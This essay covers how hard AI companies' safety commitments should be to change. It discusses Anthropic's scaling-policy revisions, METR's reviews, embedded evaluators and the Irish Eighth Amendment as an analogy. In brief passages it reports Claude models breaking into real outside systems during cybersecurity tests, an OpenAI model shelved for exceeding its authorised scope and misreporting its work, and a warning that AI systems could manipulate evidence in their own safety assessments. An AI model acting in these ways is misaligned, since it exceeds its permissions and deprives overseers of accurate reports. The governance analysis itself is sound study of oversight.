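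The July edit made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose the fastest sustained progress without AI's help was 10 points a year on some index of capability. Progress is now 10 points a year with AI's help, but would have slowed to 5 without it. Under version 3.1, this pace could cross the threshold because it is double the pace without AI. Under version 3.4, progress would also have to reach 20 points a year. Version 3.4 also requires that the trend "seems likely to" produce even greater acceleration, while version 3.1 required only that it could.

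Anthropic gave a sensible reason for this edit. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and steady progress is weak evidence of that. The company also conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Adding a past rate of progress as a second benchmark makes part of the test easier to check.

Anthropic published each version and explained most of the changes, so it would be unfair to infer bad faith from these edits. But they show that it can be hard to tell whether an edit weakens a framework, which is a problem for any rule that requires consent only when it does. Version 3.1 made the threshold easier to cross in one way, by adding the replacement of research staff, and arguably harder to cross in another. If the company decides which edits are clarifications, it can avoid asking for consent,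 so whoever holds the veto would have to decide that too.

### Judging a model under pressure

Even with a fixed threshold, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed it. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had reached the upper research threshold or the higher of the two weapons thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thought this could badly damage the company with little benefit to the public. This created the pressure he described to judge that models were below a threshold, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

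Karnofsky was defending the rewrite, so he had reason to stress the pressure, and he was not a neutral judge of his colleagues' decisions. His account is still valuable because companies rarely admit to this kind of pressure. It also fits the model, since if the company had been unable to amend the policy, its only lawful way to avoid a pause would have been a favourable judgment about capabilities.

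The evidence often leaves a developer room to judge a model's risk as either high or low. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue well enough that the risk of helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This uncertainty can last a long time, and meanwhile the outcome depends on what the policy requires when the company is unsure.

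Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Under version 3.0, the research threshold applies once Anthropic determines that a model has the capability. An inconclusive test could therefore trigger safeguards under version 2.1 but have no effect under version 3.0.

Even a developer's own employees can disagree about what its commitments require. According to Karnofsky, some employees believed that the ASL-3 security standard required protection against skilled colleagues with authorised access to model weights, while others thought it required less. Under version 2.1, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer would use their judgment to resolve unintentional ambiguities, and the developer promised only to try to clarify them in the next update.

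### What outside reviewers found

The research organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its findings give some idea of how much an outsider can learn with different levels of access.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating R&D was very low. METR, which had seen some non-public material, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The review had some influence on the text, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along lines the two had discussed.

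Anthropic claimed in its next report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. Three METR researchers assessed that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

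The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting readers see a critical review, but a developer's permission is a poor basis for enforcement.

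METR had much better access for its next assessment, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement does not show that Anthropic was wrong. But under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and a reviewer who disagrees can only publish an objection.

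### A text that also trains the model

Some developers publish a second kind of text, a "constitution" that describes how their models should behave. It works very differently from Ireland's. In the RSP, Anthropic says its public constitution "shapes and defines" its models, because the company uses it to train them as well as to inform the public.

Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, uses a written text to shape a model's behaviour. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and Anthropic uses these choices as a training signal. If the company changes a principle and trains its next model on the new text, that model may behave differently.

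An Irish amendment changes the instructions that judges and officials follow, but not their characters. A developer that deleted a principle about accepting human correction from a model's constitution might produce a model less willing to accept correction. Requiring outside consent for changes would therefore be more valuable for a model's constitution than for an ordinary policy, since whoever held the veto would have a say over part of the training.

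That veto would still leave a large gap, because a model may not follow the text. Training is imperfect, and the company can change its training data or methods without editing the text. Anthropic plans to search its internal development records for training that departs from the constitution. Those records would be much better evidence than the published text, but the company holds them too.

A developer may also use a model to help assess that same model. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. The RSP warns that future systems may do much of the research behind such assessments and could manipulate the evidence. A mistake in training could then weaken one of the checks meant to find it. An amendment rule doesn't address this danger, though developers can reduce it by using other models and human reviewers.

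### Evaluators inside the company

The best response to these problems is to let outsiders see the evidence as it accumulates. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It also said that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

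Preparing for outside scrutiny has already helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January.

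Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, so the company relied partly on its own model to check its models' behaviour. The episode involved an oversight, not a concealed breach, and Anthropic's staff found the missing incident. But the episode is still good evidence that an outside request can raise p, the chance of detection.

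Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first assessment with this deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

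That concern is reasonable on safety as well as commercial grounds. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore know that the public case is incomplete, but have to trust METR about what was left out. Even full access would not have settled everything, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain.

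In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will each examine the company within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the finding concerned a model the company was about to release.

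Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

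The objection about independence is serious, but METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, which counts against the strongest version of it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can report a problem but cannot order Anthropic to fix it. Gyges points out that Anthropic could also end the arrangement. METR's access would be more secure if the law required it, or if Anthropic could not cancel the agreement without the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent.

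### Staff and the law

Employees can detect some breaches that visitors would miss, because they know which tests the company skipped and which results it discounted. Anthropic has improved its reporting channels since version 2.1, when reports of noncompliance went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must offer more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to that officer. The board must receive quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

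These channels mostly carry information upwards inside the company. If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board but only "may" tell the public. Staff may also raise safety concerns publicly, but the July edit reduced the number who can compare the unredacted Risk Report with the public version.

The evidence matters more because developers can be legally liable for false statements. California bans materially misleading claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Investors in a publicly traded company can also sue under federal securities law, where damages can be far larger than California's fine. They usually have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a misleading statement and that they lost money as a result. An employee's memo or an evaluator's report could help prove that the company knew or was reckless.

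This makes a secret breach riskier, and it may deter a company from defending an interpretation that its own staff have told it is wrong. It does much less to prevent an honest but generous judgment that a model falls below a threshold. Karnofsky's account suggests that the pressure is greatest on such judgments, and a court would struggle to call one false if the company's tests were inconclusive and its outside reviewers were unsure.

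## How hard a safety commitment should be to change

Outside evaluators can help hold a company to its written commitments, but that is only worth doing if the commitments are good. A company will weaken or drop a commitment that is too easy to change as soon as it becomes burdensome, while one that is too hard to change can force the company to do something useless or even dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which started an argument about which mistake is worse.

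### The case for binding the company

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster explains why a rational person might want to give up a choice. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their ears with wax and ignore any order to release him, because he knows the song will make him want to be released and that this would be a mistake.

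For Elster, binding oneself requires setting up a causal process in the outside world that makes the right choice more likely later, as Ulysses did when he had his deafened crew tie him to the mast. A firm resolution alone does not count. Setting up the process must also be easier than resisting the temptation would be. If-then commitments meet this second condition, because a company can adopt them years before they become burdensome. A policy that the company can rewrite meets the first condition only if other people will penalize the company for rewriting it.

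Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic should face consequences for breaking its safety commitments. He gives the company credit for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

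Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it in unfavourable conditions. He thinks Anthropic used the RSP to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments while governments were more open to strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputes parts of this but agrees that staff statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, which he says "merits criticism".

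Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, is harsher. He says that when AI companies promise to take an expensive safety measure later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due", and he can recall only one exception. On this view, the old promise was never a limit, because it only stopped the company from doing things it did not want to do anyway.

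The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a public statement accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Center for AI Safety led the statement, and more than 1,000 people have signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with its conduct, and the organisers also cite the company's decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. But the signatures are weak evidence of support for stricter commitments, because the signatories include Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

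Some of the sharpest critics do not think Anthropic should have kept the old text. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would. They want companies to face consequences for breaking promises. Entrenchment could help indirectly. If a company could give up the power to change a commitment on its own and chose not to, employees and investors would know, before relying on the commitment, that the company wanted to stay free to change it.

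### The case for staying free to change

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks the story of Ulysses is a poor guide to constitutions. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he contrasts a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend with a woman torn between rival religious views. She settles on one, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, with instructions not to return it. Months later she has doubts and asks for it back. The drinker's friend protects the drinker's sober judgment from a temporary impairment. If the woman's friend refuses to return the key, he favors one of her considered opinions over another.

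Waldron argues that citizens who disagree about rights are more like the woman. They disagree in good faith, and an entrenched rule gives one side's answer a lasting advantage, even over people who had no part in choosing it. Elster later came closer to this view in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he accepts that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, not themselves.

The objection is weaker against a company. Waldron defends citizens' equal right to decide on the laws they live under, and a board of directors has no similar right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. A company with a finished model that its own policy forbids it to sell also looks rather like the drinker. But Waldron's argument counts against locking in an answer to a question that careful people still disagree about, such as whether a pause by one company would make the world safer.

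Holden Karnofsky argues on more practical grounds that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it predicted badly. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first RSP if he had expected people to treat it as so hard to revise.

Karnofsky gives Anthropic's security work as one example. The ASL-3 standard led the company to concentrate on measures such as limiting how fast data can leave its network, which slows the theft of the large files that hold a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from ordinary security work that protects against many more threats.

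Karnofsky was more worried about the next level. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models crossed the higher thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. He also thinks a pause would be unwise if rivals did not join it, because some of them would see an opportunity and Anthropic would look alarmist when it could not yet prove that its models were dangerous.

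Some of Karnofsky's evidence supports the other side. He believes that the RSP made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, because a public requirement got many teams with other priorities to cooperate. He concludes that safety goals should be ambitious but achievable. That is sensible for a work plan but not for a limit, because if nobody can make a model safe enough, that is a reason to stop rather than to choose an easier goal.

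Mowshowitz points out that anyone who dislikes commitments can appeal to uncertainty. He also doubts that a company will fear missing an aspiration as much as it feared breaking a promise. Another critic he quotes, I.M.J. McInnis, objects to treating the political climate as a given, because Anthropic's chief executive has himself publicly disparaged the idea of a pause.

Karnofsky accepts that revising a policy should involve some friction. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is wrong. Requiring outside consent is compatible with that, because someone other than the company would judge the merits before the change takes effect.

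### Thirty-five years of the Eighth Amendment

Irish abortion law is a good test of these arguments because voters put one answer to a disputed question in the constitution, where it stayed for 35 years. Abortion was already a crime in 1983 under a Victorian statute, but the Oireachtas could have repealed that statute on its own. After voters adopted the Eighth Amendment that September, the Oireachtas needed their approval to lift the ban.

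| Vote | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1983 | Adopt the Eighth Amendment | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| November 1992 | Exclude the risk of suicide as a ground for abortion | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| March 2002 | Exclude the risk of suicide as a ground for abortion | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| May 2018 | Repeal the Eighth Amendment | 66.4% | 33.6% |

The Irish Times' *Poll to introduce Eighth Amendment in 1983 had 53.7% turnout* puts turnout at just over 68 per cent in 1992 and 42.8 per cent in 2002. In 2018 it was 64.1 per cent.

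About two thirds of voters approved the Eighth Amendment in 1983, and about two thirds voted to repeal it in 2018. If Ireland had required a two-thirds majority for any amendment, the Eighth would have passed by about 3,000 votes, and its repeal would have failed by about 6,000, even though Yes votes outnumbered No votes by more than 700,000 in 2018. A supermajority rule can therefore preserve a commitment long after most people have turned against it.

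Supporters of the amendment can regard it as a success. When Ireland did legalise abortion more widely, voters had first given their permission.

Opponents see a majority that bound people who had no vote. Nobody under 52 in May 2018 had been old enough to vote in 1983, so very few of the women whose pregnancies the amendment still governed had been able to vote on adopting it. Thousands of women a year travelled to Britain for abortions. Voters could not propose repeal themselves, and no government put it to a referendum before 2018. Waldron's objection fits this history well.

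The X case of 1992 is closer to Karnofsky's worry about writing rules for an unknown future. The Attorney General obtained a High Court order that barred the 14-year-old at the centre of the case from leaving Ireland for nine months. The Supreme Court then ruled that a risk of suicide could justify an abortion. The 1983 amendment was intended to prevent abortion, but it led first to a child being confined to the country and then to constitutional backing for some abortions, and few of the people who campaigned for it can have wanted either result.

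The law then stayed unclear for years. In November 1992 voters protected the freedom to travel abroad for an abortion, but the Oireachtas took until 2013 to pass a law on the abortions that the court had allowed. By then Savita Halappanavar had died of sepsis in a Galway hospital that had refused her request for a termination during a miscarriage.

A binding safety framework is easier to justify than the Eighth Amendment was, because it restrains the company that adopts it, while the amendment mainly restrained women and their doctors. But a framework also depends on technical predictions, so bad wording is likely to cause trouble within months instead of years. This favors protecting a short statement of what the company must not do and leaving out detailed instructions. A short statement would not fully solve the problem, since the Eighth Amendment was only one sentence long and the courts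 still had to decide what it meant.

### Standards that companies kept without a lock

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, and could carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. The evaluations covered whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

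OpenAI could have lowered its standard without anyone's permission, but it gave up a launch instead. This is good evidence that a standard can bind a company without being entrenched. The test was fairly mild, though, because OpenAI still had the previous model to sell and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also have their own reasons to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A harder test would be a safeguard that delayed a product for a year and protected only people who would never buy it.

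In November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model until January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the delay, and the company says it will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors did not obviously object to the delay.

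Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Six weeks may not be long enough to qualify. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Outsiders would like to know in advance which it will do, but a company can't give them much assurance while it remains free to change its standards. Amodei says he hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, and there are several ways to do that while still allowing them to change.

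### Easy to strengthen, hard to weaken

A one-way rule lets a company strengthen a safety commitment easily but makes weakening one difficult, for example by requiring outside consent. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have introduced Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026 on its own authority. It would have needed outside consent to drop its general promise to pause and to turn demanding security standards for future models into industry-wide recommendations.

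The difficulty is deciding what counts as weakening. GovAI notes that Version 3.0 added sabotage by AI models as a category of risk and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. GovAI's researchers were rather negative about the rewrite at first, but became more positive as they studied it. If experts can change their minds about the overall effect, a company can usually find a respectable argument that its package of changes is an improvement.

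A stricter test avoids weighing gains against losses. A change would count as weakening if, in any situation, the new text permitted something that the old text prohibited. Version 3.0 would have counted as weakening under this test, whatever it added elsewhere, and Anthropic could have adopted the additions separately.

This test would also catch many sensible changes, such as Anthropic's longer interval between rounds of testing. Whoever held the veto would get frequent requests to approve such changes and might start granting them without much thought.

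A one-way rule could also discourage new promises, since a company would hesitate to adopt a safeguard it might never be able to drop. To reduce this problem, new commitments could stay easy to change for a one-year trial and then lock automatically, provided that the company could not extend the trial the way the Irish parliament extended its eight-year period in 1929.

### Principles and technical detail

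A policy can also protect its principles more strongly than its technical detail. A draft treaty to restrict AI development, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does this in its article *Treaty Revision Process*. A majority of an executive council can approve changes to specific definitions and methods, but fundamental changes to an article's purpose or to the voting procedures require an amendment. At least a third of the member states must support considering an amendment, and every state must then accept it.

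There is also a quicker route, in which an amendment the council recommends passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. Silence counts as consent, much as it did in Facebook's user votes, but here a single objection blocks the change. The council cannot use its majority to abolish the states' veto, because changes to voting procedures need an amendment.

If the RSP had worked this way, Anthropic's board could have changed the timing of tests or its choice of security tools by itself. It would have needed outside consent to remove the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so it could not have adopted version 3.0 alone. But the board could have addressed some of Karnofsky's complaints, such as his objection to the emphasis on limiting data leaving the network, without changing that promise.

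Definitions are the weak point of this design. If a treaty banned training runs above a certain amount of computing power, a council that could raise the limit could keep the ban's stated purpose but set the limit so high that the ban prohibited nothing. Anthropic's edits to its research threshold show how much can depend on a definition. A definition that determines when a principle applies therefore needs the same protection as the principle. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes the design attractive, because thresholds are among the parts of a framework most likely to need correction.

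### Waiting periods and emergencies

Under a waiting period, a company can make any change it likes, but must publish it some time before it takes effect. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, although Thomas says many staff had been able to see fairly similar drafts for at least three months. Sixty days' public notice would therefore have been little burden on the company. Critics could have pointed out what the change log omitted while the board could still respond, though the notice would not have stopped the rewrite.

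A waiting period would have made more difference to version 2.2. A 30-day wait would have prevented Anthropic from relying on the narrower security standard when it released Claude Opus 4. Waiting periods have the most effect just before a deadline, when a company also has the most reason to change its rules.

Waiting periods do less to constrain a company that plans ahead, because it can publish a looser commitment early and have it in force before it is needed. The waiting-period rule also has to cover changes to itself, and even then a 60-day wait cannot delay a determined company for more than 60 days.

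In November Anthropic adopted a waiting period that applies to its use of new models rather than to changes in its policy. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and Amodei said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This slows the risky step itself, whatever the policy says elsewhere, but Anthropic still sets the length of the wait and could end it.

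Any rule that slows changes needs an exception for real emergencies. A company could depart from its policy immediately, give its reasons to an outside reviewer within days, and return to the policy unless the reviewer agreed to an extension. Anthropic could not have used this exception for version 3.0, because it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky thinks waiting for the emergency would have been worse. He fears a last-minute retreat would teach other companies to drop any commitment that became inconvenient, and he doubts it would alarm anyone. An outside reviewer would partly address these concerns, because the company would have to produce evidence and the reviewer might refuse the change.

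Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. The Oireachtas declared a state of emergency when the Second World War began in September 1939 and did not end it until 1976, when it declared another over the conflict in Northern Ireland. A company's exception should therefore expire unless the reviewer renews it. But a company might justify each renewal with secret information about a rival that the reviewer could not check.

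### Commitments that depend on rivals

A company can also promise strong safeguards on condition that its competitors use them too. The RSP was conditional before and after the rewrite, but GovAI points out that Anthropic reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under version 3.0, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

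The starting point determines what happens when developers don't know what their competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't know. Suppose two developers each promise to match the other's safeguards, but neither can see the other's work. They can keep strong safeguards if both start with them, but if both start with weak ones, they can stay there indefinitely while each truthfully says it is waiting for the other.

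An entrenched version of the old rule would have kept the higher starting point until someone outside Anthropic confirmed that a rival had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not try to show this in February 2026, so the entrenched rule would have blocked the switch.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says that the company is committed to doing as well as its competitors or better if all of them are transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz replies that "reality does not grade on a curve", and a dangerous model is no safer when a rival's is just as dangerous. Because the promise also depends on all competitors doing the right thing, one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it, and the industry will nearly always have one.

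A better condition would name the competitors in advance and let an outside body decide when it had been met. Many treaties take effect only when a set number of countries have ratified them. A commitment offered to five developers could likewise take effect once four had signed, if competition law allowed it. No developer would be bound alone, which answers much of Karnofsky's objection, but the four would still have to decide how far ahead they were willing to let the fifth get.
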